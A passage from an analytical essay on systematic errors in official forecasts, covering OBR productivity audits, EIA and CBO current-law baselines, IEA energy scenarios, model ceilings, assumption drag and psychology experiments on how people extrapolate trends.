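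The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official economic forecasts, takes its interest rates from the markets instead of forecasting them. Zarnowitz, in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, suggests that economists should answer mainly for mistakes in their models, and less for wrong assumptions about outside events. That seems fair when judging economists, but it is less useful to a finance ministry, which has to pay the interest on its debt regardless of who got the rate wrong.

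### Limits to life expectancy

In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year since 1840. That figure rose in nearly a straight line, by close to three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan.

Over the same period, experts kept announcing that life expectancy was close to a maximum. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at just under 65 years. Women's life expectancy in New Zealand was already higher, though he didn't have the figures. Oeppen and Vaupel found that, on average, some country exceeded such a limit five years after it was published.

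This is perhaps the clearest case of a premature reversal forecast, since the trend had run for a century and a half and the experts gave precise numbers. But the evidence has its own selection problem, because a list of broken limits excludes any that still stand. The trend line also follows whichever country is ahead at the time, while a national pension fund covers the population of a single country.

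The trend has since slowed. At the old pace, women's life expectancy in the leading country would have reached about 90 by 2023, but in Japan it was about 87. A forecaster in 2002 would have been right to expect slower gains, but not a ceiling at 85.

### Turns that forecasters missed

Forecasters of economic growth mostly err by missing reversals rather than predicting them too early. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast had predicted only five of the 153. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical to the private ones.

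Recessions happened in roughly one country-year in ten, so a forecaster who always predicts growth will be right about 90% of the time. That makes growth a sensible central forecast in most years and explains part of the poor record. It doesn't explain why forecasters were slow to lower their figures as a recession got under way, the gradual revision that Nordhaus described.

Forecasters sometimes predict recessions that don't come. In October 2022 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63%, but the economy kept growing.

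Road traffic is a better comparison with solar or oil, because the forecasts look decades ahead. In 1989 the British transport department forecast that traffic would grow 83% to 142% from its 1988 level by 2025. By 2024 it had grown a little over 40%, about half the growth in the low forecast. Traffic levelled off in the mid-2000s, but successive official forecasts still climbed from the latest figure. On a chart, they fan out above the actual outcome, while the IEA's solar forecasts fan out below it.

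American forecasters made the same mistake when driving in the United States levelled off at about the same time. Driving picked up again from about 2014, so a deep recession and expensive petrol had caused part of what looked like a permanent turn. A forecast cut to zero growth in 2013 would have been too low within a couple of years.

### Productivity in Britain

British productivity, measured as output per hour worked, is the best case for asking whether audits help, because the law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess the accuracy of its own forecasts at least once a year. The OBR has published forecasts since 2010.

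The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) puts productivity growth at 2.1% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.6% a year in the 2010s. The OBR expected growth to return to roughly its old rate. According to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, it projected a pick-up "time and time again" while productivity stayed flat. This is the same mistake as forecasting a recovery in birth rates, and the forecasts were too high, so the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) are positive.

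In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, published with its March 2025 forecast, the OBR conceded that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. Over ten years, it had lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2% to 1¼%. Christensen and Thwaites (2025), in *Trend setters*, estimated that cutting the assumption by 0.2 percentage points would leave a £14 billion shortfall in the public finances by 2029–30, equivalent to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax.

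Each annual audit covers one year. The 2026 edition assesses forecasts for the financial year 2024–25 and reports differences as outcome minus forecast. The table reverses the signs to match the convention used here.

| Error for 2024–25, in percentage points | Forecast of March 2024 | Forecast of March 2023 | Scenario of July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Inflation | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
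| Growth in average earnings | −2.5 | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Bank of England interest rate | −0.6 | −1.5 | −4.8 |

Three of the four rows are negative throughout, but this is weak evidence of bias because all the forecasts are for the same year. The OBR traces most of the errors to one event, the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. A single year's audit is useful for finding out why a forecast went wrong, but the OBR's occasional reviews of its whole record are better suited to detecting a persistent bias.

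The right-hand column also shows how much discretion an auditor has. The OBR's official five-year forecast dates from March 2020, just before the first lockdown. In the main report, the OBR evaluated its central scenario from July instead, on the grounds that the March forecast predated any real understanding of the pandemic. This is reasonable, and the March figures are in a supplement, but an auditor who sets aside forecasts spoiled by unforeseen events will tend to make the record look better.

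### Whether the audits changed the forecasts

In October 2017 the OBR published an audit showing that productivity had grown by an average of only 0.2% a year over five years, while its latest forecast was for growth to reach 1.8% by 2021. Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK* reported the OBR's warning that a lower forecast would weaken the outlook for the public finances. A month later the OBR cut the figure to 1.2%, the largest reduction it has made.

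The timing suggests that the audit mattered. But the OBR had been publishing audits for years by then, and had lowered the forecast twice in 2016 without coming close to the recent average. The audit may also have been meant to prepare the public for a decision that the same people had already largely made.

The OBR still expected a recovery after the 2017 cut. Its *Productivity growth long term* explains that the 2018 long-term projections assumed productivity growth would rise again to 2.0% a year from 2030–31 onwards. The OBR based its case for this on the rises and falls of the past two and a half centuries. Because the forecast recovery was more than a decade away, annual audits would not be able to test it for a long time.

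After that the medium-term figure hardly moved for eight years, apart from a 0.1-point cut in March 2020, although the audits continued for most of this period. Christensen and Thwaites complained that the OBR didn't explain what would make it change the figure. They also complained that its assumption was halfway between the figures for the decades before and after the crisis, even though the earlier decade was becoming less relevant every year. They proposed that the OBR review the figure annually and publish its conclusions before starting the detailed forecast.

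A second round followed in 2025. In July the OBR reported that it had overestimated growth by 0.7 percentage points at a five-year horizon, according to City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy*. In November it cut its medium-term productivity forecast from 1.3% to 1.0%, citing Britain's long-run performance, the latest data, and structural changes such as weaker trade and an ageing population. It did not cite its own past errors, though they may well have influenced the decision.

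Even the lower figure includes a recovery, with underlying growth rising from 0.3% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2030. The OBR expected the effects of past shocks to fade and AI to add about 0.2 percentage points by the end of the period. Its forecast was still at the top of the range of other forecasts for Britain.

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, called the cut premature in *Navigating in the fog*. One of its reasons was that statisticians typically revise a year's productivity growth by about 0.6 points, up or down, within three years.

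That warning now looks more justified. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new way of measuring hours worked, because its main household survey had increasingly overstated them. On the new measure, productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019 instead of 0.7%, so the slowdown after 2008 was smaller than earlier figures showed (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*).

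The revision reduces the OBR's measured errors. Someone who had forecast growth of 2.2% a year for that decade would have expected productivity to rise by 24%. On the old data it rose by 7%, so the forecast level was 16% too high. On the new data it rose by 14%, so the forecast level was 9% too high. The forecasts were still too optimistic, but a good part of the apparent bias came from an error in the official statistics. A tester therefore needs to record which version of the outcome data the audit used, and to repeat the test when the data change.

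The revision also makes the 2025 cut harder to defend. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 level (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles 2026, *Q3 2026*). That is growth of about 1.2% a year, almost exactly the assumption the OBR had just abandoned. If the new method leaves growth before the crisis at about 2.1%, the old rule of taking the midpoint of the two decades' growth rates would now give about 1.7%.

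This evidence is too weak to justify calling the cut a blunder. The growth figures are volatile (4.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, then 2.5% in the year after), and the ONS may revise them again. In October 2025, Christensen and Thwaites suspected that the official hours figures were wrong. They put recent productivity growth at 1.6% over the year, against −0.5% in the official data, but still thought a lower forecast was sensible because one good year is weak evidence about the next five. The episode does show, however, how a forecaster can correct for a long run of errors in one direction just before the data move the other way.

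The revision matters less for the public finances than it seems to, because tax revenue depends on total output and the new method changes only the hours. If people worked fewer hours than the statisticians thought, each hour produced more, but the economy was the same size. Correcting the hours therefore doesn't change the error in the OBR's July 2020 scenario, which had GDP growing by 20.5% over the five years to 2024–25, when it actually grew by 18.1%.

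The OBR had little chance to use the new figures in its forecast for the October 2026 Budget. It completed the economic forecast, excluding the effects of new policies, on 8 September (OBR, *Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026). The ONS released the new series the following week (Jessop, *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, 2026). The next outlook will be the first that the OBR can prepare with the new hours data from the start.

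## Causes in the rules forecasters must follow

Some official forecasters show a trend ending because their rules require it. They must produce a current-policy baseline, which assumes that laws and policies will stay as now written, including any expiry dates. If a subsidy is due to expire in three years, the baseline must show what would happen without it, even if the legislature has always renewed it.

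### A tax credit with an end date

American wind power is the best-documented case. The owner of a new wind farm could claim a federal tax credit for each kilowatt-hour the farm generated in its first ten years. Congress gave the credit an end date, then repeatedly renewed it, sometimes after letting it lapse.

The main projection in the EIA's yearly outlook, called the Reference case, has to follow the law as enacted. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022* (2022), that includes the dates when laws are due to end, although Congress often extends wind and solar credits from year to year. The rule shapes the forecast as follows:

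1. The EIA enters the credit's end date into its model.
2. In the model, developers hurry to finish wind farms before that date, because later ones would earn less.
3. After the date, construction drops.
4. In reality, Congress renews the credit and developers keep building.
5. The next edition starts from a higher level and puts the drop after the new end date.

The EIA's Reference case, published in December 2008, projected that American wind capacity would reach 44 GW in 2014, a third below the actual 66 GW. In February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law that extended the tax credit for wind power, and in April the EIA reissued the forecast with the new law included. The new version projected 66 GW for 2014, almost exactly right, as EIA (2016) pointed out in a reply to critics. The 22 GW difference between the two versions is a fair estimate of the error caused by the rule.

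The agency chose this example to defend itself, and the close match was probably partly luck, because Congress renewed the credit again in January 2013, which nobody could have included in a model in April 2009. Still, Howard Gruenspecht, then the EIA's deputy head, made a reasonable case in *Renewable Generation Technologies* (2016) that the agency's wind projections were fairly accurate once the assumption about the credit matched what Congress did. He also quoted a Politico article that gave 44 GW as the agency's forecast for 2030. If both dates are right, the original projection showed wind power hardly growing for 16 years after 2014.

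The assumed end of the credit moved from 2012 to 2020 and then to 2025. With the 2025 date, the EIA projected that nearly half of the wind capacity added in 2021–2050 would be built before the credit ended. The projected annual rate of building was therefore more than four times as high before that date as after it.

A single renewal affects the near future most. EIA's *Extended tax credits could raise projected renewable electricity capacity and generation* (2013) estimated that the January 2013 renewal would raise wind generation by 34% in 2016 and 17% in 2040. Total renewable generation would be 9% higher in 2016 and 2% higher in 2040, because some developers would build earlier than planned and the extra wind would partly replace other renewables.

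Permanent credits make a bigger difference in the long run. In 2016 the EIA estimated that keeping them would raise wind and solar generation in 2040 by 30%, according to Utility Dive. The rule mattered less in the EIA's 2022 projections. Keeping the credits until 2050 raised wind generation in 2050 by 21%, but raised the combined share of wind and solar only from 34% to 38%. The EIA expected both to stay competitive without much help.

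The rule explains the EIA's solar forecasts less well. According to Politico's article, the agency expected 12 GW of solar by 2030, but the country already had 21 GW in 2015. Congress had extended solar credits too, but the EIA admitted that it "did not anticipate the sharp decline in solar PV costs".

A current-policy baseline consistently errs in the same direction only if legislatures tend to change their laws in one direction. Legislatures did this for wind for many years. The United States cut back its support for clean energy in 2025, so the same rule will have made earlier baselines too high, because they had to assume that support would last as long as the law then provided.

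### The budget baseline in Congress

The Congressional Budget Office has less freedom than the EIA because its rules are mostly in statutes. These rules require it to project spending, revenue and debt under current law, which CBO says gives lawmakers a benchmark for judging proposed changes. The baseline keeps expiry dates because, if it assumed that Congress would renew a tax cut, a bill to renew it would appear to cost nothing.

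The income tax cuts of 2017 were due to end after 2025, so CBO had to show revenue rising from 2026. *Understanding the CBO Baseline*, published by the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns on the federal debt, said at the time that Congress would most likely extend the cuts. The Peterson Foundation, which also works on the debt, estimated that this would cost nearly $4 trillion over ten years, before interest. Congress extended the cuts in July 2025, so the revenue increase expected from their expiration did not occur.

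American budget experts call a baseline "current law" if it keeps the expiry dates and "current policy" if it extends the expiring provisions.

CBO's baseline assumes that some expiring laws will continue and others will end. Federal law requires CBO to assume that a spending programme will continue past its end date if Congress created it by August 1997 and it costs more than $50 million a year. CBO must also assume that taxes dedicated to trust funds will continue. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget explains in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* that such exceptions apply where a strict reading would be clearly unreasonable. Temporary tax cuts without an exception end on schedule in the baseline, so whenever Congress renews one, deficits turn out larger than CBO was allowed to show.

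CBO has tried to reduce the problem by publishing an alternative scenario. One version, according to the Peterson Foundation, assumed that the lower tax rates would become permanent and that other expiring tax provisions would be extended. Planners who wanted the more likely outcome therefore had to look beyond the headline figures.

### How the IEA treats policy

The IEA's rules are looser, and they have changed. Support schemes in its Current Policies Scenario used to end on their expiry dates. In the 2025 version they continue past those dates, but governments never strengthen them. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japanese cars, which used about 5 litres of fuel per 100 km in 2016 and must reach about 4 by 2030. New cars stay at 4 litres after 2030 in the Current Policies Scenario, while in the Stated Policies Scenario they improve to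 about 3 by 2050.

Even when a standard has no expiry date, the trend in the Current Policies Scenario ends with the last tightening written into law. Governments seldom set such standards more than ten or fifteen years ahead, so improvements that depend on them tend to flatten within that time. This resembles the horizon effect in oil forecasts.

But the IEA also makes assumptions that no law requires. It says that new technologies spread more slowly in the Current Policies Scenario than in recent years because of weak grids, scarce finance and other obstacles. Evans notes that in the 2025 edition, electric cars' share of sales in India and the United States never rises above its present low level. Tim Gould, the IEA's chief energy economist, told the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange that his team takes a "slightly more downbeat view" in this scenario of how well governments will connect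 renewables to the grid. People who agree about every policy can still dispute these judgements.

The expiry rule can't be the only cause of the flat lines in the solar projections either, because *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* also shows them in the scenario where schemes are renewed.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, yet the main scenarios in its 2026 *World Energy Outlook* barely changed from the year before, according to Evans. The agency put further government responses into a separate case, in which oil and gas decline faster. That is consistent with its rule, since governments had not yet firmly developed those policies, but a reader who looks only at the main scenarios will miss the faster decline.

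### Whether a scenario is a forecast

The IEA's standard reply to criticism is that "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast". The scenarios are meant to help governments compare where different policies lead. If a government then adopts stronger policies and the outcome differs, the scenario has served its purpose.

This argument has some merit. The EIA's 2008 wind forecast was wrong mainly because Congress changed the law a few weeks later, and the agency could show this by rerunning the forecast. Rerunning the IEA's old solar scenarios with the policies that governments later adopted would settle much of the argument over them. If the results were still far too low, the policy assumptions would not be the main problem.

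*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?*, from Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed, disputes the reply. The IEA had said that its New Policies Scenario assessed where current ambitions were "likely to take the energy sector", which is a claim about what policies will achieve and can be wrong. Unearthed argues that the scenarios failed by that standard, because solar grew far faster than governments' ambitions did. It offers no measure of ambition, so the argument is hard to check, but the flat lines in the scenario with renewed policies are consistent with it.

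The agency also judges what is likely when it chooses to. It dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 because it found such a future "difficult to imagine", and in 2025 it called sustained growth in coal demand "highly unlikely". But when the podcast's host, Jason Bordoff, asked Gould which of the two policy scenarios looked closer to current events, Gould declined to choose and said the IEA was in a sense "delegating that choice to the reader".

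Many readers treat official scenarios as forecasts. Bordoff, who directs an energy policy centre at Columbia University, said he had always taken the baseline as the closest approximation to where the world may be heading, though he allowed that this might be a mistake. According to Synapse Energy's *AEO Renewables Working Group Meeting February 9 2016* (2016), a record of a meeting about the EIA's outlook, most users concentrate on the Reference case and pay much less attention to the alternatives. Mills, in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, criticises the IEA from the opposite side to Greenpeace, but he too treats its scenarios as forecasts. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, conclude from a review of earlier research that disclaimers make no difference, because people treat scenarios as predictions when they make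 decisions. These sources don't measure how common the habit is, but I found nobody on either side of the argument who uses the scenarios the way the IEA intends.

Products labeled "forecast" have made the same mistake, including the IEA's five-year renewables reports. Their main case assumed that governments would leave grid and finance problems unsolved, so a policy rule may have affected them too. That explanation doesn't apply to CBO's interest rate forecasts, which aren't tied to any expiry date.

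### Forecasts tied to a target

A central bank's inflation forecast usually returns to the bank's target within two or three years, largely by design. The bank chooses the interest rate that it expects will bring inflation back to target, so a forecast that ended elsewhere would imply that the bank had chosen the wrong rate.

Some central banks base their forecasts on the interest rates that financial markets expect, not the rates they plan to set themselves. Their forecasts can then show inflation missing the target, which suggests that the bank will depart from the rates markets expect. The European Central Bank's staff forecast this way, yet their inflation forecasts have still tended to drift back towards 2%. In March 2014 they projected inflation of 1.5% for 2016, but it was 0.2%. In December 2021, when inflation was about 5%, they projected 3.2% for 2022 and 1.8% for 2023, but it was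 8.4% and then 5.4%.

The arithmetic is much like the UN's for birth rates, but a central bank can push inflation towards its target, and nobody has a comparable tool for the birth rate. Inflation in the euro area did return to about 2% by 2025. Readers can therefore learn little about how a central bank sees inflation from the last year of its forecast. They can learn more from the first year and from the path of interest rates behind the forecast.

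The IEA's net-zero scenario has an even more rigid end point, 1.5C of warming in 2100. Emissions have kept rising, so each edition needs a steeper fall and a larger temporary overshoot to reach it. Peak warming was just below 1.6C in the 2024 edition, 1.65C in 2025 and 1.7C in 2026. These changes reflect only how long governments have delayed, although the editions plotted together would look like a series of forecasts that predicted a reversal too early.

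### Pressure from governments

Governments put pressure on the bodies that forecast for them. In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the IEA or leave it, and complained of "scenarios that are more politically popular", according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). An American withdrawal would be a serious financial loss for the agency, since the United States provides about a quarter of its funding according to the article, or 14% according to Evans.

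Evans reports that the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario in 2025 after heavy American pressure. The IEA said the scenario was worth revisiting because the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed. Both may be true. It is much less clear that pressure changed the numbers within any scenario. The 2025 Stated Policies Scenario moved the peak in gas demand from before 2030 to 2035, but American policy had changed by then, and the IEA's rules required it to account for that.

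This pressure also came far too late to explain the solar forecasts of the 2000s and 2010s. Unearthed asserted that the IEA was either politically constrained or ideologically biased, but gave no evidence that anyone had interfered. BloombergNEF, a private company with no member governments, also underestimated solar.

The need for approval may also influence forecasts, though less visibly. Göke and colleagues note that the *World Energy Outlook* lists more than 100 officials and outside experts who gave advice or reviewed drafts. They argue that scenarios for government agencies tend to reflect political consensus because that makes them credible. This consultation could plausibly have lowered the solar figures, but that is conjecture.

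### Continuity and blame

An official body has good reasons to keep its methods the same from one edition to the next. If the EIA applies one rule every year, users can see what a new law changes. Keeping the forecasts close to last year's is harder to defend. Nordhaus found that forecasters revise in small, predictable steps, but that pattern doesn't show why they do so. They may want to avoid admitting that the last edition was badly wrong, or they may need several years of data to believe that a trend has changed.

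Fear of blame could have a similar effect. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for one's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. Suppose a failed unusual forecast draws three times as much criticism as a failed conventional one. To minimize expected criticism, a forecaster should publish the unusual forecast only if she thinks it has more than a 75% chance of being right. At 60%, she would publish the conventional forecast even though she believed it was probably wrong.

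Some evidence suggests that people in this field worry about appearances. Göke and colleagues cite a study in which researchers avoided an environmental group's scenario because citing it would not "look serious", although they did not question its quality. Those researchers were using forecasts, so it is only a guess that official forecasters shade their own figures for the same reason.

Fear of blame also can't explain the direction of the error by itself, because it pushes forecasters towards whatever their colleagues expect. In solar, colleagues expected growth to end, but in economics they usually expect it to continue.

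### Forecasts that change the outcome

Published forecasts can influence what they predict, which makes their accuracy harder to judge. In the 1970s, prominent French scenarios showed electricity demand rising steeply, and the country expanded nuclear power to meet it. The scenarios were based on a mistaken idea of how demand followed economic growth. But Göke and colleagues report that the state-owned power company then promoted electric heating to make up the shortfall in demand, and the forecasts came true.

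A simple formula shows what this does to the signed error. Let *U* be what would have happened without the forecast, *F* the forecast, and *k* the fraction of the gap between them that people's reactions close:

signed error = (1 − *k*) × (*F* − *U*)

If solar installations would have reached 200 without a forecast of 100, and *k* is 0.2, they reach 180 instead. The signed error is then −80 rather than −100, so the forecast looks more accurate than it should. In the French case *k* was close to 1, and the error almost vanished. But as long as *k* is below 1, the error keeps its sign, so a long run of errors on one side is still evidence of bias.

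Göke and colleagues suggest that higher IEA projections could have encouraged more investment in solar. If so, the agency's true error was larger than the measured one. But Unearthed observed that solar manufacturers kept expanding their factories, which they would hardly have done if they had believed the IEA. The effect of the projections, *k*, was therefore probably small.

The formula fails when people act to prevent what a forecast shows, and a correct warning can then look like a mistake. This could happen with the EIA's baseline. A forecast that wind construction will collapse when a credit expires gives the industry a good argument for renewing it. The EIA designed the baseline to help lawmakers compare renewing the credit with letting it expire, though it would be hard to prove that the forecasts ever swayed Congress.

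Construction times offer a partial check on whether forecasts miss because people react to them. The EIA estimates that a wind farm takes about three years to develop, so investment prompted by a forecast can have little effect on wind capacity in the first year or two. Solar farms take less time, but the IEA's solar forecasts were often wrong in their first year, when few investors or governments could have read them, changed their plans and finished building.

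## Causes in models and in judgement

When no law or policy rule accounts for a predicted reversal, the prediction comes from the forecasting model, from the judgement of the people who build the model and adjust its results, or from both. Examples are the UN's forecast of a recovery in birth rates and CBO's 2013 forecast that interest rates would more than double within four years.

### Turns built into a model

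A model's structure can make it forecast a turn even when nothing in the data suggests one. Forecasters can test for this by running the model on an invented series that never turns, such as thirty years of steady growth. If the forecast still turns, the turn comes from the model rather than the data.

A fixed long-run level can bend a forecast away from the recent trend, as in the UN's fertility model, which assumes reversion to such a level. A ceiling, such as a maximum share of wind and solar in a power grid, is a value that the series may approach but not pass. A cap on growth limits how much a quantity can rise in a single year, so a tight cap bends the forecast immediately.

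Modellers have good reasons for including such limits. A quantity that grows 25% a year is about 70,000 times larger after fifty years, and nobody would publish that forecast. The difficulty is working out where the limit lies while the series is still far below it. In the usual equation for growth towards a ceiling, called logistic growth, the growth rate shrinks as the ceiling gets closer:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

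Here *y* is the current value, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. (Hubbert's equation for oil has the same form, with the total recoverable oil as the ceiling.) Suppose *r* is 25%. A series at 5% of its ceiling grows 23.75% a year, and a series at 10% of its ceiling grows 22.5%. To tell whether the ceiling is twenty or ten times the present value, an analyst therefore has to detect a difference of 1.25 percentage points. The yearly growth of solar installations has varied far more than that, so the difference would be undetectable, and in practice the modeller has to assume a ceiling.

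### Why new data don't remove the error

Forecasters usually update a model's starting point with each new forecast. If they leave unchanged the value the model approaches in the long run, the error recurs, and it can grow if that value is a fixed level.

In an invented country, the fertility rate starts at 1.50 and falls by 0.05 every year. The model assumes that the rate will move towards a long-run level of 1.75, closing 10% of the gap each year. The table shows its forecasts for five years ahead.

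| Forecast made in | Latest rate | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.25 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| Year 5 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.00 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| Year 10 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.75 | +0.56 | +0.25 |

The signed error has two parts:

signed error = *h* × *d* + (1 − *ρ*^*h*) × (*μ* − latest rate)

The first part of the error is the decline the model misses, at *d* a year for *h* years. The second is the recovery the model adds, where *μ* is the long-run level and *ρ* is the share of the gap between *μ* and the latest rate that remains after each year. As new data lower the latest rate, the gap widens and the second part grows. Even perfectly accurate birth statistics would not reduce the error, which shrinks only if someone lowers *μ* or removes it from the model.

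A cap on growth in the model produces a steadier error. If a quantity grows 25% a year but the model allows at most 5%, every new forecast will be 41% too low three years ahead, even if it starts from the latest data.

A model with a ceiling forecasts well until the series reaches that ceiling. Suppose the same quantity starts at 100, and the model lets it grow at the true rate up to a ceiling of 200. The forecasts for the first three years are exactly right, at 125, 156 and 195, but the fourth is 200 and the outcome is 244. Each new forecast levels off at 200 until the data pass that level and the modeller has to raise the ceiling. Life expectancy passed successive published limits in this way.

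The flat lines in the IEA's solar forecasts began higher in each edition, so a fixed ceiling on annual installations can't have caused them. A cap on growth could have, and so could a ceiling raised every year.

Fixed assumptions can also make a forecast turn too late rather than too early, depending on what the modeller has fixed. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed American energy forecasts from the 1970s. Actual use in 2000 was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the range that forecasters had considered plausible. Their models generally assumed that relationships within the economy would change only gradually, and the forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil shocks. According to the sociology website The Society Pages, population experts in the 1930s assumed that American fertility would stay roughly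 constant, but a baby boom followed.

### Assumption drag

The American political scientist William Ascher coined the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping a core assumption after the data have contradicted it. In *Forecasting* (1978), he examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that core assumptions mattered more to accuracy than the choice of method, and that some of the worst errors came from assumptions kept too long. If he was right, a more elaborate model will do little to help a forecaster who puts an outdated assumption into it. It may even make the assumption harder to find. Craig and colleagues warn that in very detailed energy models, deeply buried assumptions can drive the main results.

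Some delay in revising a forecast is reasonable, because a forecaster can't tell at first whether a bad year is temporary or the start of a lasting change. Suppose a demographer is 90% sure that fertility will soon recover. She thinks the chance of a further fall each year is 40% if she is right and 80% if she is wrong. Each fall then halves the odds in favour of a recovery. After three falls she should be 53% sure, after six 12%, and after ten less than 1%. So even with a strong prior belief, she could defend her forecast for about three years. Real data are less clear-cut, since one year's fall is seldom independent of the last, but it is still hard to defend the same forecast for twenty years.

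Forecasters who keep an assumption for that long often have a second source of evidence that seems to support it. Concord Coalition's *Has the Baby Boom Gone Bust?* traces the Social Security Trustees' assumption of two births per woman to a national survey. Since the early 1980s, women in the survey had said they expected slightly more than two children on average. Relying on the survey was reasonable, because the yearly birth rate falls when women postpone births, even if they eventually have as many children. But it also meant that no fall in the yearly rate could count against the assumption as long as women still said they expected about two children.

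Forecasters can reduce assumption drag by revising their assumptions sooner, but those who do so after every surprise will mistake temporary changes for trends. Japan's official demographers made this mistake when they raised their long-run forecast after a small pick-up in births.

### Experiments on how people extend trends

When people extend a trend by eye, they tend to flatten it. Their forecasts are too low for rising series and too high for falling ones, which psychologists call trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations:

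- Under-adjustment: people start from the last point on the chart and move too little away from it.
- Context: people pull each forecast towards the average trend of the other series they have seen in the experiment.
- Adaptation: people have learned from life that steep trends usually fade.

Under-adjustment can make a forecast too flat, but never too steep. Harvey and Reimers therefore looked for series that people would extend too steeply.

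In their first experiment, members of the public saw charts of 50 past sales figures and clicked where they thought the next eight would fall. Each person did this for 20 charts. Everyone saw some curves that were speeding up, and about half the participants also saw some that were levelling off. The researchers analysed forecasts from 662 people after removing outliers. Participants damped most of the accelerating curves, but they extended the levelling-off curves too steeply. Two curves appeared in both versions of the experiment, and forecasts for them were lower when the other charts in the session were flatter.

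The second experiment used straight lines, and the researchers paid participants and gave them bonuses for accuracy. The table gives some results for the 243 people in the analysis. Slopes are in pixels per period, and noise means random scatter around the line.

| True slope | Other lines in the session | Forecast slope, low noise | Forecast slope, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Steeper | 0.89 | 1.20 |
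| 3.8 | Flatter | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8 | Mostly steeper | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | Flatter | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People's forecasts were too flat for the steepest line and too steep for the gentlest one, by a factor of two when the data were noisy. Under-adjustment can't explain errors in both directions. People also gave different forecasts for the same line, with a slope of 3.8, depending on which other lines they saw, which fits the context explanation.

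Harvey and Reimers removed the context in their third experiment by showing each person only one series. The 965 people in the analysis still damped straight lines and accelerating curves, so context can't be the whole cause either. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people adapt to the growth rates they see in the world, including those they have just seen in an experiment.

That conclusion depends partly on a fragile result. Participants in the third experiment also extended levelling-off curves too steeply, but the effect was small and not statistically significant with the outliers included. Without that effect, a mixture of under-adjustment and context would fit all three experiments about as well as adaptation does. Harvey and Reimers describe other evidence that favours adaptation, a 1983 experiment by Gideon Keren in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from made-up figures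 that were growing exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the growth much less.

Not every study finds that people flatten straight trends when extending them. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that they extended straight ones precisely and with little bias.

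If adaptation is the right explanation, industry experience could make forecasters worse at spotting exceptions. An energy analyst who has spent twenty years watching power demand grow by 2% a year has learned that 30% growth doesn't last. This is a guess, since the participants were anonymous volunteers who clicked on invented sales charts with no model or colleague to consult.

In the third experiment, forecasts were also slightly higher when the chart was labelled as profits than when it was labelled as losses, either from optimism or because people expect managers to fix a bad trend. A similar hope might lie behind some forecasts that birth rates will recover, but the difference in the experiment was under 3 pixels on series that spanned about 300.

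### Exponential growth

The errors are much larger when a series grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the first published experiment on this in 1975. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise its result as a simple model. If a series truly grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step, people extend it by a factor of

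*α* × *e*^(*βb*)

where *α* is 1 or slightly more and *β* is typically below 0.2. People therefore do use a constant growth rate, but one that is far too low. Take a quantity that grows 25% a year from 100. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, people would extend it at 4.6% a year and reach 125 after five years, a level that the quantity actually passes after one. The true figure is 305, so the signed error is −59%. A no-change forecast would be only a little worse, at −67%.

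Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged exponential growth considerably less when they saw it presented as a decreasing series. Even then, only about a quarter of participants gave the statistically correct answer when working from numbers.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Because they were estimating past cases, their error was not a failure of prediction.

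*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises the classic experiment, using its rise to prominence during the pandemic as a case study of how flawed research can become self-fulfilling. The later studies make the basic finding fairly safe, but they don't establish the exact value of *β*, which I would not apply to official forecasts.

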